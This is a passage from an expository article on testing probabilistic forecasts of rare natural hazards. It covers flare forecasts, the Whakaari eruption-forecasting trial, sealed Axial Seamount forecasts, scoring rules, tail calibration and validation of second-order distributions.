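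The X-class results were more erratic. Forecasts above 20% tended to be too high, and the 48-hour curve on the reliability diagram crossed the diagonal several times. Some of this may be chance, because the forecasters choose from about 15 fixed probabilities and rarely use the higher ones. If they had given a 50% chance on ten days, and the true probability was 50%, there would be a 17% chance of flares on three or fewer of them.

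Camporeale and Berger also compared the forecasts with simple baselines. These are the Brier scores for some of them, 24 hours ahead:

| Forecast | M-class | X-class |
|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Past frequency for similar sunspot numbers and quiet spells | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Same as the day before | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Average of several simple methods | 0.12 | 0.07 |

The official forecasts have the best score in both columns, although Camporeale and Berger conclude that they do not outperform the baselines. They base that conclusion mainly on converting each probability into a yes-or-no prediction with a 50% cut-off. At that cut-off, the official forecasts catch only 8% of the days with X-class flares, while repeating the previous day's outcome catches 21%. But few users who fear an X-class flare would wait for a 50% chance before acting. With a 5% cut-off, the official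 forecasts catch 93% of those days, though 93% of the warnings are false alarms.

The Brier score is hard to interpret for rare events because better and worse forecasts get nearly the same score. Camporeale and Berger distrust it because always ruling out an X-class flare scores 0.026, which looks excellent, but always forecasting the average frequency of 2.6% scores slightly better, at 0.025. An official score of 0.02, rounded to two decimal places, could mean a skill of anywhere from about 1% to 40% over always forecasting the average.

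Their evidence on X-class calibration also conflicts. They call the forecasts too high because of the reliability diagram, but too low because the best cut-off was only 5%. The second argument is mistaken. They chose the cut-off that gave the largest difference between the hit rate and the false alarm rate. If the event's overall frequency is s, warning on a day with probability p improves that difference when

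p/s > (1 − p)/(1 − s), or p > s.

The best cut-off for perfectly calibrated forecasts is therefore close to the event's frequency, not 50%. For X-class flares that frequency is 2.6%, and 5% is the next probability forecasters can choose. For M-class flares it is 21%, and the best cut-off was 20%.

The hardest case is a sudden X-class flare after more than 30 days without one, which could endanger astronauts outside their spacecraft. With a 5% cut-off, the forecasts caught 56 of the 66 such flares, missed 10 and gave 1,257 false alarms. Camporeale and Berger consider this unreliable, and missing ten flares is serious. However, a flare followed 4.3% of the warnings and only 0.17% of the forecasts below the cut-off, a 25-fold difference that is valuable to anyone who can easily postpone a spacewalk.

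### How many windows a test needs

The rule of three also shows how long a test must be. If an event has a 1% chance in each window, a test needs about 300 independent windows (3/0.01) for a 95% chance of including at least one event. With one-year windows, the test would take about 300 years.

Checking the probability takes much longer. Suppose a forecaster gives 2% in every window and the true frequency is 1%. Over 300 windows, the forecasts imply six events, and about three will occur. But if 2% were right, there would be a 15% chance of three or fewer. A test at the usual 5% significance level needs about 1,000 windows to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the error.

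Until an event occurs, the forecaster who gave the lowest probabilities has the best score, even if those probabilities are too low. Suppose one forecaster gives the correct 1% in each of 50 windows and another gives 0.01%. There is a 61% chance that no event occurs, and the second forecaster then scores better under both rules. A single event reverses the order, with total logarithmic scores of 5.1 for the first forecaster and 9.2 for the second.

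Scientists can collect more outcomes by including smaller eruptions or more volcanoes, but skill at forecasting small eruptions may not carry over to large ones. Shorter forecast windows increase the number of forecasts without adding eruptions.

### Eighteen months at Whakaari

From February 2020 to August 2021, scientists ran a machine-learning forecasting program on live data from Whakaari, the New Zealand island volcano where an eruption had killed 22 people in December 2019. Every ten minutes, the program used readings from one seismic station to calculate a score for the next 48 hours, and it issued a warning if the score passed a threshold. In earlier tests on past data, it had issued warnings before five of seven eruptions, with about 12 false alarms for each correct warning.

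Whakaari did not erupt during the trial, so the trial could not test whether the system would have caught an eruption. The lack of an eruption was not surprising, because the volcano had had four eruptive periods in the nearly nine years before the 2019 eruption, and at that rate the chance of none in 18 months is about 50%.

The trial revealed a fault that the earlier tests had not. The system gave three false alarms, all linked to earthquakes elsewhere. Two came during a swarm about 85 km to the north, and the third followed three very large earthquakes between New Zealand and the Kermadec Islands. The shaking raised the signal at the volcano, and the program couldn't distinguish this rise from volcanic tremor.

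The developers then added a filter that removes short bursts of strong shaking, and rescaled the data so that no frequency band would dominate. They decided to retrain the model after the first eruption in a sequence. When they ran the revised system on the same 18 months, all three false alarms disappeared. This is weak evidence that the revision works, because the developers designed it with those alarms in mind. Some volcanologists argue that a machine-learning forecaster should start a new live trial after every change, but eruptions are so few that a system that developers keep improving might never complete a trial.

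The developers also tested the model on the earlier eruptions, withholding each eruptive period in turn and training the model on the others. With their preferred threshold, the revised system would have issued warnings on 124 of 3,234 days, and five of the six eruptions before December 2019 occurred during those warnings. The chance of an eruption within 48 hours was 8.1% during a warning and 0.064% otherwise, a 126-fold difference.

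The 8.1% comes from five eruptions in 62 two-day windows. Even if those windows were independent, the exact 90% interval would run from about 3% to 16%. The developers also chose the threshold after seeing how it performed on the same eruptions, which probably makes the result look too good. The test used 465,357 forecasts, but six eruptions in four eruptive periods provide nearly all its information about whether the system can recognise an eruption in advance.

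The December 2019 eruption was a fairer test, because the developers had left it out when they set the threshold. The system would have given a warning about 16 hours beforehand and kept it in force for four days afterwards. Its skill over this period was slightly negative (−0.02 on a logarithmic score) because the warning came late and lasted so long. A second version, which converted the model's output into a continuously changing probability, had a skill of 0.33. Its probability peaked at about 4% before the eruption, hundreds of times its lowest value.

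### Testing the experts

On 2 December 2019, a week before the eruption, the volcano's monitoring team had also estimated an 8% to 14% chance of an eruption within four weeks. The average for a four-week period was about 5%.

Each day after the eruption, while rescuers prepared to return to the island, the team estimated the chance of another explosion. The estimates from 11 to 14 December were between 40% and 60%. No explosion followed, and the team's forecasts scored much worse than a constant forecast based on the long-term eruption rate. The scientists may have raised their estimates to protect the rescuers. They were also working in an unfamiliar situation, with strong tremor and signs of magma close to the surface.

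This is weak evidence of a general bias. The developers calculated that past sequences at Whakaari would have suggested a daily chance of about 5.5%. Over four days without an explosion, the logarithmic scores (lower is better) add up to 2.8 for a daily forecast of 50% and 0.2 for one of 5.5%. If an explosion had occurred on just one of those days, the totals would have been 2.8 and 3.1, and the experts would have scored better than the historical average.

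Montserrat has a longer record of elicited probabilities. A committee of scientists began assessing the dangers from Soufrière Hills in 1997, and Geoffrey Wadge and Willy Aspinall later reviewed its assessments up to 2011. Fourteen years of meetings produced far more forecasts to score than two weeks at Whakaari, but these forecasts all concern one long eruption, and successive ones rely on much of the same evidence. If the committee misunderstood how the volcano worked, that mistake could affect dozens of forecasts. A good score would be strong evidence that the committee could judge Soufrière Hills, but weaker evidence that another team could judge a different volcano.

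### The forecaster's dilemma

If a forecast of an 8% to 14% chance of eruption is right, about nine in ten such periods should pass without one. The public pays little attention to those periods, but after a fatal eruption the same forecast can look like a failure. If people judge forecasts only on the disasters that happened, the best strategy is always to predict disaster, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

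Suppose there are 10 eruptions in 1,000 windows. A careful forecaster gives a 20% probability of eruption in 40 windows, which include 8 of the eruptions, and 0.2% in the others. An alarmist gives 90% in all 1,000.

| Forecaster | Brier score on the 10 eruptions | Brier score on all 1,000 windows |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.71 | 0.008 |
| Alarmist | 0.01 | 0.80 |

If forecasts are scored only on the eruptions, an alarmist forecaster easily beats a careful one whose probabilities are perfectly calibrated. This happens because the Brier score is no longer proper when evaluators select cases by their outcome. Evaluators can safely select cases by something known when the forecast was made, such as whether the volcano was showing unrest.

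Forecasts of severity have the same problem, because judging them only on the heaviest ashfalls rewards anyone who always predicts heavy ash. A weighted proper score avoids this by giving more weight to high thresholds, not to years with extreme outcomes. One common version is

∫ w(x) [F(x) − 1(y ≤ x)]² dx,

where F(x) is the forecast probability that the ash load will be x or less, y is the observed load and w(x) is the weight. The term 1(y ≤ x) equals 1 if the load was x or less and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the Brier scores for every threshold, and an evaluator who cares about collapsing roofs can set the weight to zero below 300 kg per square metre.

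Forecasts for years without ash still count under this rule. Suppose the evaluator uses only two thresholds, 300 kg and 1,000 kg. In a year without ash, an alarmist who gives probabilities of 50% and 30% for exceeding them scores 0.34, while a forecaster who gives 1% and 0.4% scores about 0.0001.

### Checking the tail

Weighted scores don't solve the problem of testing forecasts of the most extreme events. Suppose two forecasters agree about every ash load up to 1,000 kg, but one puts the yearly chance of a heavier fall at 1 in 10,000 and the other at 1 in 100,000. If the first is right, their expected Brier scores for that threshold differ by only about 8 billionths. A larger weight would multiply both this difference and the random variation in the scores by the same factor.

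Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, cite a proof that no proper score can reliably distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong tail. They add that weighted scores have the same limitation, and that combining several scores does not remove it. They propose checking the tail's calibration directly, in two parts.

The first check is how often outcomes exceed a high threshold t. If forecasters add up the probabilities they gave for exceeding 300 kg and get 20, there should be about 20 such ashfalls. The second check is how far the outcomes exceed the threshold. For each outcome y above t, the evaluator calculates

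Z = [F(y) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)],

which gives its position within the part of the forecast distribution above t. If the forecasts are right, the values of Z should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose there are 20 ashfalls above 300 kg and Z is above 0.9 for eight of them, when two would be expected. The forecasters have then predicted the number of heavy falls correctly but underestimated how heavy they would be.

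Both checks are necessary. A forecaster could describe the sizes of heavy ashfalls perfectly but overstate their probability tenfold. Allen and colleagues also give an example of a forecaster who gets the average chance of an extreme right but relies on irrelevant information. This forecaster passes the first check but badly underestimates the extremes that occur.

Errors in opposite directions can still cancel. In another of their examples, the forecaster's tail probabilities are 50% too high half the time and 50% too low the other half, at random. The forecasts pass both checks on average. The evaluator can find the fault only by examining the high and low forecasts separately, which takes even more data.

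Tail calibration is formally defined in the limit as the threshold rises towards the largest possible outcome, but in practice evaluators must choose a threshold low enough for some outcomes to exceed it. Allen and colleagues demonstrate their method on European rainfall, which has plenty of forecasts and outcomes. A volcano with three heavy ashfalls on record gives only three values of Z, too few to reveal anything but a large error.

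### Sealed forecasts at Axial Seamount

Axial Seamount, an underwater volcano about 500 km off Oregon, is one of the best places to test eruption forecasts. It erupted in 1998, 2011 and 2015, a cable carries live data from its instruments to the shore, and it endangers nobody. The seafloor rises as magma collects beneath it and drops when the volcano erupts.

Scientists used this pattern to forecast the 2015 eruption seven months ahead, within a one-year window. "In retrospect, we got lucky in 2015," William Chadwick of Oregon State University later said in Science News' *An underwater volcano off Oregon didn’t erupt in 2025 after all*. In *Axial Seamount*, Chadwick, Nooner and colleagues (2021) expected the next eruption between 2022 and 2026. In late 2024, Chadwick narrowed this to before the end of 2025, but the volcano did not erupt. Chadwick (2026) moved the date to the end of 2026,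 joking about "moving the goal posts again". The new forecast also assumes that an eruption will need about 500 earthquakes a day.

With three eruptions in about 28 years, a one-year window chosen at random has roughly a 10% chance of containing one. Suppose a good method would be right 80% of the time. The successful forecast in 2015 then multiplies the odds that the method is good rather than lucky by 8 (0.8/0.1), and the failed forecast in 2025 multiplies them by about 0.22 (0.2/0.9). Together, the two results raise the odds by a factor of only about 1.8, so they have taught scientists very little about the method, which Chadwick has since changed.

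A separate project is forecasting the next eruption of Axial Seamount and keeping its forecasts secret until the volcano erupts. *Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment* (Lei, Sornette and colleagues, 2026) fits a model of accelerating failure to the rising seafloor and the energy released by earthquakes. The model also allows for repeated speeding up and slowing down before an eruption. It gives a probability distribution for the eruption date, which the team summarises by its median and its 25th and 75th percentiles. The approach has worked in retrospect on 109 landslides, eruptions and similar events, but this is its first test on an eruption that has not yet happened.

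About once a month, the team saves a forecast in a private file and publishes the file's hash, a string of 64 characters calculated from its contents. Nobody can work out the forecast from the hash, but changing even one character of the file would change the hash. When the team releases the files, anyone can check that they are the originals. Because the list of hashes is public, the team also can't quietly drop forecasts that failed.

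Axial had still not erupted by early November 2026, according to Oregon State University's *Has Axial Seamount erupted yet?* The latest version of the experiment, dated 10 November, uses data up to 28 October and lists twelve sealed forecasts, the first from 8 November 2025.

Advance registration matters most when there are few events, because a worthless method can easily match one eruption by luck. Suppose an analyst tries 20 independent versions of a method, each with a 10% chance of matching a given eruption. The chance that at least one version matches a single eruption is 88%, but the chance that at least one matches all five of five independent eruptions is about 1 in 5,000. If the analyst has to choose one version before the eruption, the chance of a lucky match to a single eruption is 10%.

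In the Axial experiment, Lei and colleagues plan to develop their statistical criteria for success after they release the forecasts. They could then, in good faith, favour a criterion that suits the results, such as whether the eruption date fell between the two percentiles, or how close it was to the median. They could avoid this by publishing a scoring rule and a baseline now, without revealing any forecasts. They could also set a final date for opening the files, since they now promise only to release failed forecasts "at a later date".

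Even with a rule fixed in advance, the twelve forecasts will share one outcome. They may show whether the estimated date became more accurate as the eruption approached, but they can't show how often the method works. To find that out, the team would need to repeat the experiment through several eruptions or at several volcanoes. At a volcano near a town, officials would need the forecasts immediately, so scientists would have to register them openly, with the date and the scoring rule attached.

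## Testing the interval around the probability

Evaluators can use outcomes to check whether a forecast of 10% was too high or too low, but checking the interval around it is harder because the interval should contain the long-run frequency, which nobody observes. They can check a 90% interval for tomorrow's temperature against the temperature measured that day. But when a forecaster gives a 90% interval of 2% to 23% for the yearly frequency of eruption, they see only whether the volcano erupted that year, and either outcome is possible at every frequency in the interval.

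Data from only one window per volcano can't test the interval's width. Suppose forecasters at 40 volcanoes all use Beta(1.96, 17.7), the distribution fitted earlier to five disagreeing models, which has a mean of 10% and that same interval. If each volcano's frequency is drawn independently from this distribution, the number of eruptions in one year has the same probability distribution as if every frequency were exactly 10%.

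The width of the interval starts to matter when several windows share one unknown frequency. Over two years the effect is small, and the probability of eruptions in both years is 1.44% instead of 1%. To detect this difference reliably, evaluators would need two years of data from roughly 3,000 volcanoes. With 20 years of data from each, a few dozen volcanoes would be enough.

### The ontological null hypothesis

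Marzocchi and Jordan test a second-order distribution with the ontological null hypothesis that the true frequency is a random draw from that distribution. If the outcomes make this hypothesis implausible, evaluators reject it and conclude that the forecast contains an ontological error.

Evaluators first define the experimental concept, so that everyone knows which windows count. Forecasters then fix their second-order distribution before seeing the outcomes. Averaging the binomial formula over this distribution gives the probability of each possible number of events.

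Once the windows have passed, the evaluators add up the probabilities of the observed count and of every more extreme count. The total is the p-value, and they reject the hypothesis if it is below a level chosen in advance, such as 5%. These are the probabilities for 20 windows at one volcano:

| Eruptions in 20 windows | Frequency exactly 10% | Beta(1.96, 17.7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 23% |
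| Five or more | 4.3% | 10% |
| Six or more | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Seven or more | 0.2% | 2.6% |

An evaluator testing for too many eruptions would reject the exact 10% after five or more, but would reject the beta distribution only after seven or more. A record with no eruptions would be unsurprising in both cases.

The test has to use the distribution from before the 20 windows. Updating it with seven eruptions in 20 windows would raise its mean to 23%, and seven eruptions would then look ordinary. Marzocchi and Jordan prefer the earlier distribution because it gives a more severe test.

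A rejection may mean that the distribution is too narrow or in the wrong place, or it may be due to chance, and the test can't tell these apart. The windows may also not be comparable. If eruptions at this volcano come in clusters, seven of them could belong to a single burst, and the fault would lie in the experimental concept. In their 2018 paper, Marzocchi and Jordan therefore also consider how to test experimental concepts.

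Evaluators would need long records from many volcanoes to find out whether the team's 90% intervals contain the true frequency 90% of the time. Even an endless record from one volcano would only show whether the interval for that volcano contained its true frequency.

### Wide intervals are hard to refute

If the true frequency is 30%, well above the interval of 2% to 23%, an evaluator with 20 windows has a 76% chance of rejecting the exact 10% but only a 39% chance of rejecting the beta distribution. An overestimate takes longer to detect. If the volcano never erupts, the evaluator can reject the exact 10% after 29 windows and the beta distribution after 66.

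Some of this leniency is fair, because a forecaster who admits to knowing little makes a weaker claim. But it also gives forecasters a reason to widen their intervals, and an interval from 0% to 100% can never fail the test.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) defines a form of calibration for intervals that has this property. The evaluator adds up the lower ends of all the intervals, then the upper ends, and checks that the number of events lies between the two totals. Fifty forecasts of 2% to 23% pass if there are between 1 and 11 events, and fifty forecasts of 0% to 100% always pass. Narrow intervals also fail too easily, because the definition makes no allowance for chance. Fifty forecasts of 9.9% to 10.1% pass only if there are exactly five events, which would happen 18% of the time if the frequency were 10%.

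A distribution spread evenly from 0% to 100% is slightly easier to refute than the interval alone. It gives every possible number of windows with an eruption, from 0 to 20, the same probability, 1 in 21, so an evaluator would reject it at the 5% level if all 20 windows had an eruption.

With many tests, evaluators can also detect distributions that are too wide, because these produce too few failures. Marzocchi (2023), in *Some thoughts on the testing of seismic hazard models*, points out that some observations should fall in the tails of a correct forecast. If 100 independent tests at the 5% level produced no failures, the distributions would probably be too wide, because correct ones would give that result only 0.6% of the time. This check works only if the counts are large enough for a test to fail in either direction.

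### Can a score reward an honest interval?

A proper score encourages forecasters to report the probability they believe. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether a score could also encourage them to report the second-order distribution they believe if evaluators see one outcome for each forecast.

A short calculation shows the obstacle. Suppose the mean of a forecaster's second-order distribution is m. If the forecaster reports a distribution R, let the score be L₁(R) if the volcano erupts and L₀(R) if it does not. The expected score is then

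m L₁(R) + (1 − m) L₀(R).

The expected score depends on the forecaster's belief only through its mean. A forecaster who is certain that the frequency is 10% therefore expects the same score from any given report as one whose distribution runs from 2% to 23% with a mean of 10%. No score can make honest reporting the single best choice for both, so no strictly proper score exists for second-order distributions when only one outcome is observed for each frequency.

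Bengs and colleagues also state a stronger theorem, part of which is too strong as stated. They claim that under certain conditions, no score makes honesty even one of several best choices. The problem is with one set of conditions, which requires a nearly continuous score that improves exactly when the report gives a higher mean probability to what happened. The Brier score of the mean meets these conditions, yet honesty is one of the best choices under it, along with any other report that has the same mean. This counterexample doesn't affect their result that no score can be strictly proper.

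The result matters in practice for forecasting programs that learn to report their own uncertainty. Bengs and colleagues found that some scores used in training favour distributions that are too narrow. Adding a large enough bonus for width makes the scores favour distributions that are too wide, so the width a program reports depends partly on the size of the bonus.

The result changes when each frequency has several outcomes. With k windows, the expected score can depend on the averages of φ, φ² and so on up to φᵏ. Two windows are enough in principle to distinguish any two beta distributions, because the mean and variance determine a beta distribution. They are not enough to distinguish distributions that have the same mean and variance but different shapes.

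An evaluator can then apply the ordinary logarithmic score to the probability that each forecast gave to the observed number of eruptions. The table gives the scores for 20 windows, where lower is better.

| Forecast | No eruptions | Two eruptions | Seven eruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency exactly 10% | 2.1 | 1.3 | 6.2 |
| Beta(1.96, 17.7) | 1.5 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| All frequencies equally likely | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

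The exact forecast scores best if its frequency is about right and very badly if it is far off. The widest distribution avoids a very bad score but never gets a good one. If the beta distribution is correct, its expected advantage over the exact 10% forecast is about 0.13 with 20 windows but only 0.001 with two, so random variation would hide the difference for a long time.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) similarly concludes about calibration that a few independent outcomes per case can be enough to separate chance from lack of knowledge usefully, but one is not enough. Crowdsourcing can supply several labels for the same image. For a volcano, the equivalent is several time windows with the same eruption frequency, so the test depends on the judgement that the frequency is the same.

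Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, proposes a check that works with one outcome per case. The evaluator groups forecasts that have the same second-order distribution and checks whether events in each group occur as often as the distribution's mean implies. Suppose all forecasts have a mean of 10%, but eruptions follow 15% of those with wide distributions and 5% of an equal number with narrow ones. Hoarau's check would detect this error, but an ordinary calibration check would miss it because the overall eruption rate is 10%. However, forecasters who pass Hoarau's check could double the spread of every distribution without changing its mean and still pass, so the check doesn't establish that the widths are right.

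### Scores for ranges without a distribution

A different impossibility result applies to forecasts that give only a lower and an upper probability. As *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) summarises it, Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no continuous score for such forecasts can give forecasters a strict incentive to report their range honestly without making some range score worse than a more precise forecast whatever happens.

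Suppose an evaluator scores the range of the five models, 2% to 20%, by averaging the Brier scores of its two ends. The range then scores 0.800 if the volcano erupts and 0.020 if it does not. A forecast of 11%, the middle of the range, scores 0.792 and 0.012. The single number scores better in both cases, so a forecaster who cared about the score would never give a range.

The evaluator could try to fix this by giving ranges a bonus. Suppose that, under the Brier score, no single number scores at least as well as a given range both when the event happens and when it doesn't. Then there is some probability for which a person who believes it would expect a better score from pretending to be uncertain and reporting the range than from honestly reporting that probability. This argument assumes a single outcome and a single numerical score.

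In the same example, scoring and calibration can favor different forecasts. If 5 of 100 windows have an eruption, the range of 2% to 20% contains the observed share, while 11% is more than twice that share. Yet 11% has the better average score. In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Christian Fröhlich and Robert Williamson (2024) found that the two aims, which agree for single probabilities, can conflict for imprecise ones.

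More outcomes help here too, provided they share a frequency. If a record is long enough to show that frequency almost exactly, evaluators can score a 90% interval by adding its width to 20 times the distance by which it misses the frequency. Lower scores are better, so this method rewards narrow intervals but heavily penalises those that miss. For a frequency of 15%, an interval of 2% to 23% scores 21 percentage points, and one of 9% to 11% scores 2 + 20 × 4, or 82. The method applies to an interval taken from a probability distribution, not to a range for which the forecaster refuses to give any probabilities.

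### Consistency, calibration and validation

Forecasters rarely have 20 new windows to test a distribution, so they often use the past. Marzocchi and Montanari use separate terms for tests that differ in what they can establish:

| Test | Data | Forecast compared with the data |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Used to build the model | Single or complete |
| Calibration | Independent of the model | Single distribution, such as the mean |
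| Validation | Independent of the model | Complete forecast, with its epistemic uncertainty |

In the worked example, if five eruptions occurred in 20 new windows, the exact 10% would fail a calibration test, but the beta distribution would pass a validation test. The best single estimate would look too low, but the stated uncertainty would cover the error.

A consistency test is much easier to pass. Someone who estimates a frequency from two eruptions in 20 years and then checks it against the same 20 years will find excellent agreement, whatever the true frequency is. Marzocchi (2024), in *Some thoughts on the testing phase of seismic hazard models*, warns that such overfitting is often impossible to measure and can make a model seem more credible than it is.

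Withholding part of the record while building the model makes the test more demanding. But modellers usually know what happened in the withheld years, and may have chosen their methods or their list of models with those events in mind. There is also very little to withhold when the record has only one or two eruptions.

Marzocchi also describes testing the parts of a model that have more data. For example, an earthquake hazard model combines a forecast of where and how often faults break with a model of the shaking that follows. The whole model is in doubt if the forecast conflicts with past earthquakes, but the shaking model could still be wrong even if the forecast agrees with them. The same applies to a volcanic event tree with a well-tested branch for unrest and an untested one for eruption size.

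### Pooling many places

Pooling earthquakes across a country can hide large regional errors in a model. For Italy's national earthquake hazard model, MPS19, developers tested 11 models of earthquake rates against historical earthquakes of magnitude 5.6 or more, allowing for epistemic uncertainty. No model failed against the national record of 91 earthquakes, with p-values ranging from 0.12 to 0.94. But one model with a national p-value of 0.40 had a p-value of 0.0009 in both the northern Apennines and Calabria. The developers ran 77 regional tests, and chance would rarely produce even one p-value that low in so many.

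The developers also compared the whole model with about 30 years of instrument recordings. They used stations at least 30 km apart and treated them as independent. Nearby stations can still record the same earthquake, which makes unusually high and low counts more likely than the calculation assumes. Marzocchi argues that this makes the test strict, because a model that passes would also pass a test that allowed for the correlation. This is correct, but correlated stations also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones would.

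MPS19 passed, but the test could hardly distinguish it from its predecessor, MPS04, at the shaking levels that matter most for buildings. For peak ground acceleration with a 10% chance of exceedance in 50 years, the observed count was at most 3.6 times as probable under MPS19 as under MPS04. Lowering the threshold to shaking expected about once in 50 years raised this ratio to 65–111, a much clearer comparison, but only for weaker shaking.

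Pooling also requires an assumption about whether forecast errors are independent across sites. Suppose evaluators observe 100 distant sites for one window each, with Beta(1.96, 17.7) as the distribution at every site, and count 20 events. If the errors in the site forecasts are independent, the chance of 20 or more events is 0.2%, so the forecasts fail. If all the sites share one unknown frequency because the forecasts came from the same model, the chance is about 11%, so the forecasts pass. Even when stations are far enough apart for their outcomes to be independent, an error in the shaking model can affect the forecasts for all of them.

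Marzocchi and colleagues suggest testing global ashfall models at sites too far apart for one eruption to affect several of them. Evaluators could also pool similar volcanoes, but a pooled test can miss errors that cancel. If half the volcanoes in a group have a frequency of 2% and the other half 18%, an interval of 8% to 12% contains the group's average of 10% but is wrong for every volcano. Evaluators could detect this if each volcano had a long record, because some would erupt repeatedly while others stayed quiet, but they probably could not with only one or two windows per volcano.

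### California's forecast and a million simulated years

A simulation can supply far more earthquakes than any real record. *Assimilation of deterministic multicycle earthquake simulations into probabilistic rupture forecasts* (Vazquez and Jordan, 2025) uses one to test UCERF3, an earthquake forecast for California. UCERF3 divides the faults into 2,606 subsections and lists more than 250,000 ruptures, each a set of neighbouring subsections that could break together. Its logic tree gives 720 alternative rates for each rupture.

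Vazquez and Jordan fitted a gamma distribution to the alternative rates and used it as the second-order distribution. For the outcomes, they used almost a million years of simulated earthquakes from RSQSim, a program that models how stress builds up on faults and passes between them. They matched each simulated rupture to the most similar one in UCERF3 and kept the close matches of magnitude 6.7 or more. They then calculated a p-value for each count, averaging over the gamma distribution just as the volcanic example averages over the beta distribution.

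Their first test compared individual ruptures, but even a million years was too short to test most of them. Under UCERF3, only 11,473 of the large ruptures are expected to happen at least once in that time. Of these, 6.0% failed at the 5% level, close to the share expected by chance. Vazquez and Jordan treat this as little evidence either way, because a test of a very rare rupture has almost no power.

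They then counted how often each fault subsection took part in any large rupture, which gave much larger counts. Of the 2,606 subsections, 643, or 25%, failed at the 5% level, compared with about 130 expected by chance. At the 1% level, 406 failed, compared with about 26 expected. In roughly 70% of the failures, the simulated rate was lower than the UCERF3 distribution allowed.

Vazquez and Jordan estimate that only about 11% of the failures at the 5% level are false alarms, so most of these subsections would probably fail again if tested against another million simulated years from the same program. They trace some of the disagreement to differences in the two models' fault slip rates. Other failures, such as those on the Hayward and Calaveras faults near San Francisco, occur where the slip rates are similar and seem to come from the simulated physics.

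An earlier comparison had found that UCERF3 and RSQSim produce very similar maps of shaking hazard. The newer result shows that two models can produce similar maps but differ on many of the underlying faults, and that UCERF3's 720 alternatives often don't cover the rates from a different kind of model.

Some failures may come from the test itself. The gamma distributions are narrower than the full spread of the 720 rates, partly because they fit the extreme values poorly. The test also treats subsections as independent, although a single rupture can break many of them. More importantly, the simulation is itself a model, and it leaves out, for example, seismic waves and earthquakes away from the main faults. Vazquez and Jordan stress that a conflict between UCERF3 and the simulation does not show how well UCERF3 forecasts real earthquakes.

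Volcanologists could similarly compare an event tree with a simulated magma system. If the two disagreed, it would be hard to tell which was wrong, because there is no accepted account of how magma reservoirs fail.

### Experts' intervals

When experts give intervals for quantities with known answers, as in Cooke's method, evaluators can count how many of the intervals contain the answer. Even then, ten questions are often too few to detect overconfidence. Suppose an expert's 90% intervals contain the answer only 70% of the time. A test at the 5% level has a 35% chance of detecting the overconfidence with ten questions and an 84% chance with 30.

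Skill on such questions may not carry over to estimating an unknown eruption frequency. The closest substitute would be questions about frequencies at volcanoes with long records, such as the share of months with an explosive outburst.

### Testing as the outcomes arrive

Evaluators who have waited years for data will want to check the forecast after every window. If they run a new 5% test each time, a correct forecast has many chances to fail. A sequential test avoids this by keeping a running product that starts at 1. After each window, the evaluators multiply it by the probability a rival forecast gave to the outcome, divided by the probability the tested forecast gave to the same outcome. If the tested forecast is correct, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often they check.

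Suppose the rival forecast is a constant 30%, and the volcano erupts in five of the first ten years. The total reaches 69 against the exact 10% forecast, so that forecast fails. The total reaches only 13 against the beta distribution, whose forecast rises after each eruption. The method lets evaluators stop early when the evidence is strong, but it can't make up for a lack of eruptions, and a poorly chosen rival makes it slow.

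Earthquake forecasters have much more data for such tests. *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts* covers California, where an international project generated forecasts automatically every day. Ten years gives more than 3,600 one-day windows, but earthquakes cluster so strongly that a few aftershock sequences can supply much of the evidence.

Complete forecasts of this kind are still new. In *Ontological ensemble modelling to account for different kinds of uncertainties*, Herrmann and Marzocchi (2025) fitted beta distributions to the probabilities from several short-term earthquake models. The weighted average outperformed the best single model in a test on 15 years of Italian data. That result concerns the mean, and they say validating the full distributions will require new testing routines, which they plan to develop.

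### Volcanic forecasts since 2021

In 2021, Marzocchi and colleagues knew of no volcanic forecast that met all their requirements for validation, and there still seems to be none. In their 2026 paper, Marzocchi and Montanari mention volcanic applications of the framework but no volcanic validation, and they note that forecasts of natural hazards are seldom validated in the strict sense.

Neither the Whakaari trial nor the sealed forecasts for Axial Seamount can fill this gap, because neither provides a second-order distribution for a long-run frequency.

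It is more realistic to start with a volcano that erupts often. If explosive outbursts occur in about one month in ten and do not cluster, 20 comparable windows take less than two years. A team that published a second-order distribution for such a volcano now could run the test described here before the end of 2028. With only 20 windows, though, the team would have a 39% chance of detecting that the true frequency was 30% rather than 10%.
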